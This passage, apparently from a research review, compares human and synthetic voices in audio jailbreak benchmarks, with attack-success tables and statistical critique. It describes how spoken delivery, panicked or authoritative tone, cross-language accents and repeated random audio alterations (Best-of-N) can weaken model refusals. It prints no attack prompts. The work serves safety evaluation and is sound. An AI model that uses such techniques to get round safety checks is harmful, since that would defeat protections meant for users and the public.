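Savoldi and colleagues compared spoken requests with typed ones, counting controversial and unsafe answers together. Spoken requests generally drew the most of these answers. The combined share ranged from 10% to 44% depending on the model, with Phi-4-Multimodal at the top. In most of the open models, it was lowest for text alone, higher for text with a sound clip, and highest for speech. Putting harmful requests in a human voice instead of writing therefore seems to weaken refusals, at least in those models, though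 a synthetic voice might have weakened them just as much.

### What RedVox leaves open

RedVox has no synthetic version of its spoken items, so it can't measure the gap between human and synthetic speech. Comparing its rates with those from a synthetic benchmark would not measure that gap either, because the requests, models and scoring rules would differ as well as the voices.

The comparison still needs synthetic versions of the recordings, which would be cheap to produce. A stock synthetic voice could read the same sentences, and Savoldi and colleagues spent only about $138 running the entire collection through the three commercial models. Cloning the volunteers' voices would give a closer match but would be harder to justify, because it would mean making the clones say harmful things, and volunteers who agreed to a recording have not necessarily agreed to that.

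Each request in RedVox combines speech with a typed follow-up. Savoldi and colleagues typed the follow-up to reduce irrelevant answers, because earlier research had found that models understand instructions less well when they come only as speech. This makes the results easier to interpret, but people talking to a voice assistant usually say everything aloud. The typed part also makes it explicit that the user wants advice or an opinion, which the model would otherwise have to infer from the audio.

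The requests are direct and single-turn, with no deliberate jailbreak strategies. RedVox therefore measures how models respond when an ordinary person asks for something harmful, but provides little evidence about how they respond to a determined attacker. The volunteers also read prepared sentences instead of speaking spontaneously, and their recordings averaged about six seconds.

### Other human recordings from 2025 and 2026

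*Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* (Qian and Li, 2026) mainly uses synthetic speech to study how tone of voice affects refusals, but it also includes a pilot set of human recordings called RealSpeech-20. Three English speakers each recorded the same 20 harmful prompts, which gave 60 recordings per speaking style. When the speakers were coached to sound panicked, 25 of the 60 recordings drew harmful answers. Qian and Li caution that these are not 60 independent results, since they share three voices and 20 prompts. They give no rate for the same people speaking neutrally, so the pilot shows that human recordings can draw harmful answers but not how much the panicked tone contributed.

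Larger benchmarks tend to use human speech where the words are harmless. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 26,372 items in English and Chinese. Its three tasks covering openly harmful requests, jailbreaks and unsafe instructions to software agents use synthetic speech for all 12,337 items. The 2,931 items recorded entirely by people concern privacy, such as whether a model will tell one person's secret to another. They include 586 utterances that 18 volunteers recorded for an earlier benchmark, *VoxPrivacy* (2026).

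Wang and colleagues wanted to change one property of a speaker, such as age, while keeping the words, the recording conditions and every other trait the same, and they argue that only synthesis makes this practical. This is a good reason to use synthesis in experiments about a single cue. It doesn't apply to a simple check of whether a model still refuses when real people speak the requests, because that test should also capture variation between speakers.

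People can also test models in live conversation. *Aegis* (2026) describes security tests of voice agents for banking, IT support and logistics, in which an automated attacker with a synthetic voice tried to make the agent break its rules. When people replaced the automated attacker, they got past identity checks more often, but results for other attacks were mixed. *Aegis* attributes their success to their ability to improvise. This advantage is realistic, but the comparison mixes the effects of a human voice and a human strategy. Recordings avoid this problem because every model receives the same audio.

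Published descriptions don't always agree on which benchmarks contain human speech. Wang and colleagues describe *AudioTrust* (2025), a collection of more than 4,420 audio and text samples, as using real recordings, but Savoldi and colleagues cite it among studies that rely on synthetic voices. Larger collections may well contain other human recordings of harmful requests that their papers don't highlight.

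### What recording asks of the speakers

Savoldi and colleagues surveyed their 52 volunteers afterwards. The published percentages are probably based on 39 replies, since with that total they all correspond to whole numbers of people.

Volunteers rated their comfort with several activities from 1 to 5. Average ratings for text activities were 4 or above, even for releasing harmful text. The average was lower for releasing ordinary recordings of their voices, and much lower for releasing harmful ones. Of those who answered, 61.5% said they were uncomfortable or very uncomfortable with releasing recordings of themselves saying harmful things, although they recognised that the research was important.

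Part of the discomfort came from speaking the prompts aloud. Respondents were asked whether saying a harmful prompt made them feel more personally responsible for it than writing it, and 56.4% said yes and another 23.1% said probably. Some volunteers said it was hard to find a private place to record, since a colleague or neighbour who overheard a request for drugs or weapons would not know it was research.

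Respondents' other main worry was that someone might identify their voice and connect it with the content. 43.6% had this fear, and 17.9% thought they probably did. Unlike a text prompt, a recording always carries evidence of who spoke.

Voice cloning adds to the risk, because anyone who obtains a volunteer's recording could try to make that voice say something worse. In *VIPBench* (2026), listeners heard pairs of recordings and judged whether the same person was speaking. They said yes for 69% of pairs of real recordings by one speaker, 59% of pairs in which the second recording was an AI clone of the first speaker, and 26% of pairs with two different speakers.

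These volunteers were researchers who had chosen to take part, and Savoldi and colleagues let them skip items, encouraged breaks and gave them a way to raise concerns throughout. People less interested in the research might be more reluctant. Speech researchers, though, know more than most people about what others can do with a recording, which may have made them unusually cautious. The survey is good evidence that the problem exists, but its percentages may not apply to other groups.

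### Releasing half of the voices

Volunteers could take part in RedVox without agreeing to public release. The released version has 26 of the 52 voices and 3,414 entries. Researchers must accept a licence that restricts how they use the data, and the files contain no names. Savoldi and colleagues based their main results on this version so that others could reproduce them.

To check that the smaller version was a fair substitute, they ranked the eight models by their share of safe answers on the released entries and again on the full collection. Spearman's rank correlation between the two orders was 0.98. For $n$ models without ties, it is

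$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between a model's two positions. With eight models, swapping one pair of neighbours gives 0.976, so the two orders were almost identical. The correlation was 1.00 for English, German and Italian, 0.98 for French and 0.92 for Spanish, where only about a third of the entries remained.

This check is weaker than it looks because the released entries make up 56% of the full collection, so the two rankings could hardly disagree much. Comparing the released entries with the withheld ones would have been a stricter test. The models are also far apart, which makes any ranking stable. And because most entries are typed, the result is little evidence of whether the 26 released voices are representative of all the speakers. For example, if people with distinctive accents were more likely to withhold consent, a ranking based mostly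 on typed requests would be unlikely to reveal it.

Savoldi and colleagues also compared the proportions of safe, controversial and unsafe answers. The differences were small in every language, though Spanish again stood out. Together, the two checks give outside researchers reasonable grounds for using the released version to rank models, but weaker grounds for using it to judge how a particular model responds to human voices.

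Each approach to sharing the data has drawbacks. Qian and Li withheld their dataset and code because of the risk of misuse, so nobody else can repeat their test on the same recordings. Restricted access, as in RedVox, lets others replicate part of the work, but it depends on users keeping to the terms. Attanasio (2026), who released a dataset of harmless English and Portuguese speech under an open licence, lists identifying or cloning the participants as out-of-scope uses, but this doesn't make either any harder to do. RedVox volunteers may withdraw at any time, but withdrawing doesn't remove copies that others have already downloaded.

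Hosted evaluation would keep the recordings with the researchers who made them. Developers would submit a model, and the hosts would run the test and return the scores. Savoldi and colleagues say this would have protected privacy better and let them use the full collection, but they had no long-term funding for it. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) describes a small-scale working example, VoxParity, which tests whether voice agents respond to signs such as distress in a caller's voice. Forty items are public, with audio. The rest are private, but submitted agents can be run on them on request. The public items rank systems almost exactly as the full bank does, with a correlation of 0.99. However, VoxParity's creators chose those items partly for how well they distinguish between systems, whereas RedVox's release depended on what its volunteers agreed to.

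Most of VoxParity's voices are synthetic, so it has less to protect. Hosting also wouldn't keep recordings entirely private if the model is commercial, because the audio has to go to the company's servers. Savoldi and colleagues ran their full collection, including recordings they couldn't release publicly, through Google's and OpenAI's services. Outsiders would also have to trust the host's account of what the recordings contain and how the judge scored the answers, unless the host let independent reviewers listen to a sample.

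### Whether anonymised recordings are still human speech

Nearly half of the respondents (48.7%) wanted technology that would anonymise their voices. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (2026) describes a competition for such systems, which must hide the speaker's identity while preserving the words and the emotion. They usually do this by substituting a "pseudo-speaker", which may be an artificial voice that belongs to nobody.

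Many of these anonymisation systems are speech synthesisers, which is a problem for a jailbreak test. According to *Listen to the Features* (2026), a common method is to replace the numerical description of the speaker's voice and then synthesise the speech again. *Your Voice Cloning System is Secretly a Voice Anonymizer* (2026) anonymises speech with XTTS-v2, without retraining it. Tuncer and colleagues used the same synthesiser for some of their Turkish voice clones.

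An anonymised recording still differs from ordinary text-to-speech because it begins with a person speaking. The anonymisation system can keep that person's rhythm, stress and intonation, whereas a text-to-speech system has to generate its own. How much is kept depends on the method. One of the competition's reference systems transcribes the recording phonetically and has a synthesiser read the transcription, so the result is close to ordinary synthetic speech. Another alters the resonances of the recording with signal processing and keeps much more of the original.

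Anonymised audio could therefore be an acceptable substitute for testing whether human phrasing and intonation affect refusals. But it may also sound synthetic, so it would be a poor substitute for testing whether a model treats synthetic sound differently, for instance because its safety training used synthetic voices. Researchers who use anonymised audio should report it separately from both human-recorded and synthetic speech.

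Better privacy may also make the audio less useful. Tuncer and colleagues suspected that much of what their clones failed to reproduce was small hesitations and changes of pace. These habits could also help identify a speaker, so hiding identity more thoroughly might remove some of the details that make human recordings worth collecting.

Savoldi and colleagues hold the original recordings, so they could measure what is lost by anonymising them. They could run the same models on both versions and compare the answers request by request. If the models refused nearly the same requests in both, the anonymised set could replace the original, and volunteers who had declined to release their own voices might agree to release the anonymised versions.

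## The same requests read by people and by machines

RedVox lacks a matched comparison, in which researchers give a model the same requests in human and synthetic voices. Because the words are the same, a consistent difference in the attack success rate has to come from the sound. A matched comparison therefore tests the second premise of the transfer argument, that refusal depends on the words or on features of the voice that synthesis reproduces.

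*JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared human and synthetic readings of the same requests on 12 models. On average, the models gave harmful answers to 21.5% of requests when people read them and to 22.1% when the default TTS voice did. This is good evidence against a large average effect, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of voice are interchangeable.

### Six speakers and 12 models

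Peng and colleagues collected harmful requests from four written lists, including AdvBench and HarmBench, and removed duplicates and items that weren't really harmful. This left 246 requests, averaging 12 words each. Google's TTS service read them in its default voice, which has an American accent and a neutral gender setting. Three other synthesisers (F5-TTS, MMS-TTS and SpeechT5) read the same list.

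The human speakers were six PhD students, a man and a woman from each of three groups: Chinese, Indian and White American. According to the paper's appendix, each recorded all 246 requests, for 1,476 recordings in all. The main text mentions only "a subset", but the appendix is more specific, so it is probably right.

GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 (safest) to 5, and a score of 4 or 5 counted as a successful attack. Its verdicts almost always matched those of human annotators in a check of 180 answers. The tested models always output the most probable next word, which limits chance variation.

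The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Model | Default TTS | F5-TTS | MMS-TTS | SpeechT5 | Human | Human minus default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Omni | 58.9 | 59.8 | 56.5 | 61.0 | 57.5 | −1.4 |
| VITA-1.0 | 41.5 | 40.2 | 42.3 | 41.1 | 40.7 | −0.8 |
| SALMONN | 38.6 | 39.0 | 38.6 | 37.8 | 33.5 | −5.1 |
| Spirit LM | 27.2 | 27.2 | 28.0 | 34.0 | 26.9 | −0.3 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 26.4 | 24.8 | 25.2 | 24.8 | 25.3 | −1.1 |
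| SpeechGPT | 20.7 | 20.3 | 19.5 | 22.0 | 21.0 | +0.3 |
| VITA-1.5 | 14.6 | 13.8 | 14.2 | 14.2 | 16.8 | +2.2 |
| Freeze-Omni | 13.0 | 13.0 | 13.4 | 13.0 | 12.8 | −0.2 |
| DiVA | 7.7 | 8.1 | 8.5 | 7.7 | 7.5 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 7.3 | 7.7 | 7.3 | 6.9 | 7.2 | −0.1 |
| Gemini-2.0 | 5.7 | 6.5 | 6.1 | 8.1 | 5.3 | −0.4 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 3.3 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.2 | −0.1 |
| Average | 22.1 | 22.0 | 21.9 | 22.8 | 21.5 | −0.6 |

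The models rank in the same order with the default voice and with human voices, partly because their rates are so far apart, from about 3% to 59%. Still, someone choosing between these models would have made the same choice after testing only with synthetic speech.

The rates also agree well. Eight of the 12 models have a gap of less than one point, and each of the 246 requests accounts for 0.4 points. Ten models gave fewer harmful answers to people than to the default voice. This might reflect a slight general tendency, but all 12 models heard the same six people, so a few unclear recordings could have lowered many of the rates at once.

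### The exceptions and the choice of synthetic voice

SALMONN accounts for most of the average gap. Its rate was 33.5% with human voices and 38.6% with the default voice, a difference of about 12 requests in 246. The average gap for the other 11 models is 0.2 points. VITA-1.5 had a higher rate with human voices (16.8%) than with the default voice (14.6%).

These two gaps don't appear to be specific to Google's voice. The four synthesisers gave rates between 37.8% and 39.0% for SALMONN and between 13.8% and 14.6% for VITA-1.5, and the human rate is clearly outside the range for both models. Both models may therefore respond to something that the synthetic voices share and the human recordings lack, or the reverse. The attack success rate can't show whether SALMONN refused people more often or just understood them less well.

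For some models, the choice of synthetic voice made more difference than the choice between synthetic and human speech. Spirit LM's rate was 34.0% with SpeechT5, but 27.2% with the default voice and 26.9% with people. Peng and colleagues also tested male and female American voices from the same Google service. Qwen2-Audio's rate was 15.4% with each, about twice its rate with the neutral voice (7.3%) or with people (7.2%).

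Across all the models, the male and female voices averaged 23.5% and 23.4%, about two points above the human speakers. Peng and colleagues conclude that speaker gender, accent, TTS system and human voice variation have minimal effect. That conclusion is reasonable for the averages but too strong for individual models. Human speech and the default voice may also match closely partly because of which voice happened to be chosen as the default.

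### An inconsistent baseline

*JALMBench* reports two rates for GLM-4-Voice with the default synthetic voice, 26.4% in the comparison of voices and 19.5% in the main results, although both should describe the same model answering the same audio. Using the lower rate would remove the difference in averages between synthetic and human speech, because the default voice's average would fall from 22.1% to 21.5%, the same as the human average.

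The choice of baseline matters even more for GLM-4-Voice itself. With a baseline of 26.4%, human recordings drew slightly fewer harmful answers than the synthetic voice. With a baseline of 19.5%, they drew 5.8 percentage points more, which would be the largest gap of any model. The higher baseline is more plausible here because the other three synthesisers gave rates of about 25%.

Tuncer and colleagues' pass mark for absolute error is a gap of at most 2 points for at least 80% of systems. *JALMBench* passes with the higher baseline, which puts 10 of the 12 models within 2 points, but fails with the lower one, which puts only 9 within that range.

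### What the six recordings of each request leave out

Peng and colleagues report only the average across the six speakers. SALMONN's human rate of 33.5% could mean that all six had rates near 33%, or that four had rates of 38%, much like the synthetic voices, and two had rates of about 24%. In the first case, the model would respond differently to human speech in general, while in the second it would respond differently to two people, perhaps because of their accents or microphones.

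Peng and colleagues have said they won't release the recordings in any form. Outside researchers can't use them to test newer models, which is a serious limitation because all 12 models in the study date from 2025 or earlier. Peng and colleagues could still make the results much more useful by publishing a file that lists each speaker's code, the request number and the verdict on the answer. The file would contain no voices, and it would let others calculate how much the speakers differed.

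The volunteers also read only the plain requests, so their recordings provide no evidence about the most successful attacks in *JALMBench*, which had average success rates above 90% with synthetic audio. For attacks that only change the wording, researchers could make the same comparison by having people read the new text aloud. Attacks that alter the audio signal itself have no natural human version, so researchers would instead need to test whether the altered sound survives playback in a room.

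Low rates of harmful answers also make the comparison less informative. Four of the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 8% of plain requests in the default voice. GPT-4o-Audio did so for only eight of the 246 synthetic clips, so its rate for human recordings could not have been much lower, and the 0.1-point gap between the two rates is weak evidence of agreement.

### Why similar averages do not prove equivalence

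Two voices can have similar success rates even when different requests succeed in each. To detect this, researchers need the paired outcomes, meaning the model's answers to the same request in both voices. For one model and one speaker reading $n$ requests, let $b$ be the number that draw a harmful answer only in the synthetic voice, and $c$ the number that do so only in the human voice. The difference between the two rates is

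$$\frac{b-c}{n}$$

VITA-1.0's gap of 0.8 points amounts to two requests in 246. For a typical speaker, $b$ could be 2 and $c$ could be 0, in which case the voice almost never mattered. The gap would be the same if $b$ were 52 and $c$ were 50, but the voice would then have changed the outcome for 102 requests. *JALMBench* doesn't give $b$ and $c$, so it provides little evidence about whether the same requests succeed in both voices.

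The paired outcomes also determine how precisely the researchers have measured the gap. When $b$ and $c$ are similar, the standard error of the difference is approximately

$$\frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}$$

The 95% confidence interval around VITA-1.0's gap would be about plus or minus 1 point if 2 outcomes changed, and about plus or minus 8 points if 102 did.

A small or noisy study may miss a real difference between two voices, so a statistically nonsignificant result doesn't show that they are equivalent. To test for equivalence, researchers should decide in advance on an equivalence margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. They can claim equivalence if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin. If the interval includes zero but extends beyond the margin, the result is inconclusive.

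The right margin depends partly on the model. A margin of five percentage points might be acceptable for LLaMA-Omni, whose rate is near 60% in any voice. It would be far too wide for GPT-4o-Audio, because a rise from 3.3% to 8.3% would mean two and a half times as many harmful answers.

### How much six speakers can tell us

Having 1,476 recordings sounds like enough for a precise estimate, but they come from only six people. If a model finds one speaker hard to understand, this could affect all 246 of that person's recordings. Statisticians call this clustering. Its cost is measured by the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an estimate:

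$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here $m$ is the number of recordings per speaker, and $\rho$ is the correlation between outcomes for the same speaker. Dividing the number of recordings by the design effect gives the number of independent trials that would be equally informative.

Suppose that six speakers each record 246 requests, the attack success rate is 20%, and $\rho$ is 0.02. The value of $\rho$ is invented, since Peng and colleagues don't report the variation between speakers. With this value, speakers' true success rates have a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points, so most would fall between about 14% and 26%.

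- The design effect is $1 + 245 \times 0.02 = 5.9$.
- The 1,476 recordings are worth about 250 independent trials.
- The 95% confidence interval for the human rate is about plus or minus 5 points, compared with 2 points if clustering is ignored.

Even 5 points is slightly too low, because six speakers are too few to estimate the variation between speakers well. A calculation that allows for this gives about 6.5 points.

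This interval applies only to the human rate. A synthetic rate of 20%, measured with one clip per request, also has an uncertainty of about 5 points. If researchers treated the two sets of answers as unrelated samples, the interval for the difference would be about plus or minus 7 points.

Pairing by request narrows the interval for the difference. Some requests get past a model in almost any voice and others never do, but this variation cancels out when the synthetic and human versions of the same request are compared. If each speaker's outcomes matched the synthetic outcomes on 90% of requests, the interval would be about 5 to 6 points, depending on whether the mismatches fell on the same requests for every speaker.

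Pairing can't reduce the uncertainty much further, because differences between speakers don't cancel out. In this example they contribute about 4.5 points by themselves, however many requests each person reads. Only recruiting more speakers would reduce that. If 24 people each recorded about 62 requests, the total number of recordings would be the same, but the interval for the human rate would shrink from 5 points to 3. RedVox is closer to this design, although its volunteers were divided among five languages.

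Researchers would need even more speakers to claim equivalence within a narrow margin. With the same variation between speakers and a margin of 2 points, they would need at least 22, even with unlimited requests and no observed difference.

If the speakers in *JALMBench* varied this much, a gap of 5 points in either direction could easily go undetected in a model with a rate near 20%. SALMONN's gap of 5.1 points could also be due to chance in which six people took part. The average over 12 models is more reliable than any single row, though less reliable than 12 separate studies would be. Judging by the table, a gap of 10 points or more is unlikely for most of these models when people read plain requests clearly, but the table doesn't establish that the rates for human and synthetic speech are within 2 points of each other.

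### Do the same requests succeed in both voices?

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) provides some of the request-level evidence that *JALMBench* lacks. It studies an attack that sends a model many randomly altered versions of a request until one succeeds. In one analysis, the researchers applied the same 480 sets of audio alterations to every request, both in human recordings and in five synthetic voices: one standard, one laughing, one nervous, and two with foreign accents. They defined a request's difficulty as the share of those sets that failed.

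For Gemini 1.5 Pro, requests that were hard in one voice tended to be hard in the others, with correlations in difficulty above 0.5 between every pair of voices, including the human one. A correlation of 0.5, however, means that difficulty in one voice accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, the correlations were lowest between the human recordings and the laughing and nervous voices, which suggests that a synthetic voice with an unusual tone is a poor substitute for an ordinary speaker.

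The two Gemini models' difficulty scores were also less correlated for the human recordings (0.58) than for the standard synthetic voice (0.73) or the other four synthetic voices (0.65 to 1.00). Human recordings may reveal differences between models that don't appear with synthetic speech. But no set of alterations succeeded on more than 4% of the human-recorded requests, so the scores depend on few successes and the correlations are probably imprecise. The correlations also don't measure whether the human recordings drew more or fewer harmful answers than the synthetic voices.

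The same work also affects how researchers should interpret paired outcomes. When the researchers resent the exact audio files that had succeeded, Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose output was partly random in this test, gave a harmful answer only 15% of the time on average. Speeding up the original clip by 10% before applying the same alterations made success about ten times less likely.

People never say a sentence in exactly the same way twice, so two readings by one person might also produce different outcomes. Some difference in outcomes between a human and a synthetic voice is therefore normal. The useful comparison is whether outcomes differ more often between a synthetic voice and a person than between two people. Peng and colleagues could calculate this from the answers they already have, since six people read every request.

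### A human check of a jailbreak

Plain requests are the easiest for a model to refuse, and a voice might matter more when a jailbreak has already weakened its refusals. In *Now You Hear Me*, Yu, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied narrative-style spoken jailbreaks, using synthetic speech in their main experiments. For a small comparison with human speech, they had people record 20 randomly chosen AdvBench prompts in a plain voice and in a firm, authoritative one.

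| Model | Written prompt | Human, plain | Human, authoritative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 45% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 60% | 70% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that the weakness is not an artefact of synthetic speech. The results support this in the basic sense that the jailbreak also worked in human recordings, which drew harmful answers to about half of the prompts or more.

The evidence about delivery is much weaker. Each prompt is worth 5 points, so the authoritative voice worked on only two more prompts for each model. If only those two outcomes changed, both would change in the same direction half the time by chance. Yu and colleagues don't say how many people made the recordings, so one speaker's manner could also explain the result.

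This test can't measure the gap between human and synthetic speech, because Yu and colleagues give no synthetic results for the same 20 prompts. Comparing it with their main experiment would be misleading. A neutral synthetic voice had a success rate of 84% against Gemini on all 520 AdvBench prompts in that experiment, compared with 60% for the plain human recordings in this one. But the rate for written prompts was also higher in the main experiment, at 86% compared with 60%. Since written prompts involve no voice, the difference probably comes from the choice of prompts or some other change between the experiments.

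### Harmless questions

Two matched comparisons with harmless questions show how models process human speech when refusal isn't involved. The maths check in *Hearing is Believing?* gave similar averages for human and synthetic voices on most measures. After misleading feedback from the user, Qwen2-Audio abandoned correct answers 66.5%, 73.1% and 70.4% of the time for the three human speakers, and 70.2% of the time for the synthetic voice, which falls within the human range.

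It did not do so on every measure. When the user gave a valid correction, Qwen2-Audio fixed its wrong answers 25.5%, 36.2% and 27.5% of the time for the three human speakers, but only 23.5% of the time for the synthetic voice. GPT-4o-Mini-Audio-Preview, the other model in the check, changed too few answers for a useful comparison. It abandoned two of its 95 correct answers with the synthetic voice, and none, one and two with the three speakers. These results concern sycophancy, not refusals.

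VoiceBench compares real and synthetic versions of 200 everyday questions that volunteers recorded, but it has no such comparison for refusals. A language model scored the answers from 1 to 5, and all six voice assistants scored higher with synthetic speech. Five improved by 0.03 to 0.21 points. VITA's score rose from 2.15 to 3.21, and Chen and colleagues suggest that noise in the real recordings caused the gap.

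*JALMBench* tested the same model, under the name VITA-1.0, and found almost the same attack success rate with human and synthetic voices. The model's difficulty with real recordings of everyday questions might not affect its answers to harmful requests, or misheard words might prevent about as many harmful answers as they cause. The simplest explanation is that the six students made clearer recordings than the volunteers did. Peng and colleagues describe the speakers but not their rooms or microphones, so the close match in *JALMBench* may hold only for people who speak clearly into a good microphone.

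## Accents and emotion in real and synthetic voices

The transfer argument also requires the tested voices to cover the range of real users' voices. Researchers often use TTS software to vary accent and mood, but a synthetic voice labeled as Kenyan may not reproduce the features of Kenyan speech that affect the model. If it doesn't, the results don't apply to Kenyan speakers.

### What "accent" can mean

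A person's accent reflects where they grew up and the languages they grew up with. It affects rhythm and stress as well as individual sounds, and it varies even between people from the same town.

Software can produce an accent in two main ways. An accent-trained voice is built from recordings of, for example, Kenyans speaking English. Its pronunciation should be roughly right, although a single voice then has to represent a whole country. A cross-language voice is built from recordings in another language and then given English text. A Japanese voice reading English may carry over Japanese sounds and rhythms, much as a Japanese learner would. But the learner has heard English words, while the software may have to infer their pronunciation from the spelling or replace sounds that its training data lacked, which could produce an accent that nobody has.

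Some researchers also use "accent" to refer to demographic groups. One attack in *JALMBench*, which Peng and colleagues took from an earlier toolkit, includes "accent conversion" into African American, Caucasian and Asian speech. The labels come from CREMA-D, a collection of emotional speech recorded by actors. They don't specify an accent, since someone labelled Asian may have grown up in Ohio and have a local accent.

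### A large gap between two kinds of synthetic accent

In *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2025) tested accent-trained voices, which they call "natural accents", and cross-language voices, which they call "synthetic accents". Software generated both. They describe the synthetic accents in the introduction as "native speakers reading English", but their methods section shows that these are TTS voices trained on other languages. Someone who read only the introduction could easily mistake the study for a comparison of human and synthetic speech.

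The researchers used the service TTSMaker to read 400 AdvBench requests in each voice. They gave the audio to five open models, chosen for refusing nearly all the harmful requests in VoiceBench. Llama Guard 3, a model trained to label unsafe text, judged the answers. The average attack success rate was 2.54% for the accent-trained voices and 11.42% for the cross-language voices.

| Accent-trained voice | Attack success rate (%) | Cross-language voice | Attack success rate (%) |
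|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3.2 | Japanese | 19.3 |
| South Africa | 2.7 | Arabic | 18.7 |
| Australia | 2.4 | Portuguese | 15.7 |
| Kenya | 2.4 | Spanish | 14.1 |
| Philippines | 2.2 | Korean | 13.1 |
| Nigeria | 2.1 | Tamil | 6.0 |
| | | Chinese | 2.8 |

The seven cross-language rates average 12.8%, but the paper reports 11.42%. Its dataset summary lists eight cross-language accents, so the reported average may include one missing from the results. That accent's rate would have to be about 1.7%, close to the 2.0% that the same models had with TTSMaker's American English. Leaving it out makes the gap slightly larger.

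No accent appears in both groups, so the gap could come from the accents themselves or from the way the software produced them. The software seems the likelier cause, because all six accent-trained voices had low rates, close to the American English one. This suggests that these models handle unfamiliar accents well when the voice was trained on English speech. The cross-language voices also differ a lot. The Chinese voice drew about as many harmful answers as the accent-trained ones, and the Japanese voice drew about seven times as many. Perhaps some of these voices read English competently and others garbled it.

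Word error rates could help test this explanation. Roh and colleagues report them in an appendix, but only for the accent-trained voices and only after adding effects such as echo. They report none for the cross-language voices, whose intelligibility is most in doubt.

The published figures show that even an accent-trained voice can have problems of its own. With added echo, the word error rate was between 0.10 and 0.12 for five of the six accents but 0.26 for the Kenyan one. With an effect that imitates whispering, the Kenyan rate was 3.46, while the others stayed below 0.15. A word error rate can exceed 1 because a recogniser can insert words, and this one probably invented long stretches of text. The test had only one Kenyan voice, so we can't tell whether the recogniser had trouble with Kenyan English or with that voice.

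Even so, the attack success rate for the whispered Kenyan voice stayed below 4%. Poor transcription therefore doesn't necessarily lead to harmful answers, and a high word error rate for the Japanese voice wouldn't by itself explain its result.

### Accents in *JALMBench*

Peng and colleagues generated British, Indian and Australian versions of their 246 requests by changing the locale setting in Google's TTS service. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

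| Model | American (default) | British | Indian | Australian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Omni | 58.9 | 58.9 | 65.0 | 68.0 |
| VITA-1.0 | 41.5 | 40.2 | 37.8 | 36.6 |
| SALMONN | 38.6 | 19.1 | 35.8 | 34.6 |
| Spirit LM | 27.2 | 39.8 | 38.6 | 40.2 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 26.4 | 28.5 | 32.5 | 26.4 |
| SpeechGPT | 20.7 | 26.8 | 27.2 | 23.2 |
| VITA-1.5 | 14.6 | 12.6 | 11.8 | 13.0 |
| Freeze-Omni | 13.0 | 12.6 | 18.3 | 15.4 |
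| DiVA | 7.7 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 7.3 | 8.9 | 11.0 | 11.4 |
| Gemini-2.0 | 5.7 | 6.5 | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Average | 22.1 | 22.1 | 24.5 | 23.8 |

In the averages, large increases for some models offset large decreases for others. The British voice had the same average as the American one, but it drew 31 more harmful answers from Spirit LM and 48 fewer from SALMONN. Switching from the American voice to one of the others changed a model's rate by about 4 points on average, regardless of direction.

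Peng and colleagues draw two conclusions from these figures. In their introduction, they write that accents from outside the US tend to raise the attack success rate, probably because training data contains too few of them. In their analysis, they list accent among the voice differences that have minimal effect. Neither conclusion describes the individual models well. Of the 36 comparisons with the American voice, 20 show an increase, 12 a decrease and four no change. SALMONN and both VITA models gave fewer harmful answers when prompted in any of the three other accents.

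Each accent is represented by a single voice, so the effect of the accent can't be separated from the effect of the voice's other traits. For Qwen2-Audio, changing the voice mattered more than changing the accent. The male and female American voices raised its rate by about 8 points, while the other accents raised it by at most 4.

Spirit LM is a better candidate for a real accent effect. Its rates ranged from 27.2% to 34.0% with six synthetic American voices and from 38.6% to 40.2% with the other three accents. SALMONN's result looks more like a peculiarity of one voice, because its rate halved with the British voice but fell by no more than 4 points with the Indian and Australian ones. More voices per accent would help distinguish these explanations, as would separate results for the Indian volunteers, whom Peng and colleagues pooled with their other human speakers.

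Two models, Qwen2-Audio and DiVA, appear in both accent studies, and both studies include an Indian accent of some kind. Google's Indian English voice raised Qwen2-Audio's rate by 3.7 points and DiVA's by 0.4. The Tamil voice that Roh and colleagues used raised the two models' rates by 2.3 and 2.4 points over American English. These increases are modest, so a cross-language voice doesn't always have as large an effect as the Japanese and Arabic ones did.

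### Native and non-native speakers in RedVox

RedVox includes real accents, since most of its English speakers were non-native. Savoldi and colleagues used the full collection to compare the 13 non-native speakers with the five native ones. They found that the disadvantage for non-native speakers was negligible or not statistically significant in five of the eight models, and they contrast this with the strong effects in Roh and colleagues' synthetic voices.

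They ranked each answer on a four-step scale, from best to worst: safe, safe by accident, controversial and unsafe. They then tested whether non-native speakers tended to get worse answers, and measured the size of the difference with the rank-biserial correlation:

$$r = P(\text{non-native answer is worse}) - P(\text{native answer is worse})$$

The two probabilities are for a pair of answers chosen at random, one to a speaker from each group. If both groups do equally well, $r$ is 0.

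Six of the eight models had a statistically significant disadvantage for non-native speakers, but Savoldi and colleagues class it as negligible in three of them ($r$ below 0.1). The effect was small for Gemma 4 and Voxtral and largest for GPT-realtime-2 ($r$ = 0.346). Most of GPT-realtime-2's disadvantage seems to come from harmless answers to misunderstood requests, so it is a sign of poor comprehension rather than weaker refusals.

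A negligible $r$ can occur even when one group is much more likely to get unsafe answers. If answers could only be safe or unsafe, $r$ would equal the difference between the two groups' unsafe rates. If a model gave unsafe answers to 4% of requests from native speakers and 12% from non-native speakers, $r$ would be 0.08, which is negligible by the usual convention, but the model would be three times as likely to give a non-native speaker an unsafe answer. We can't tell whether anything like this happened in RedVox, because $r$ combines all four steps of the scale.

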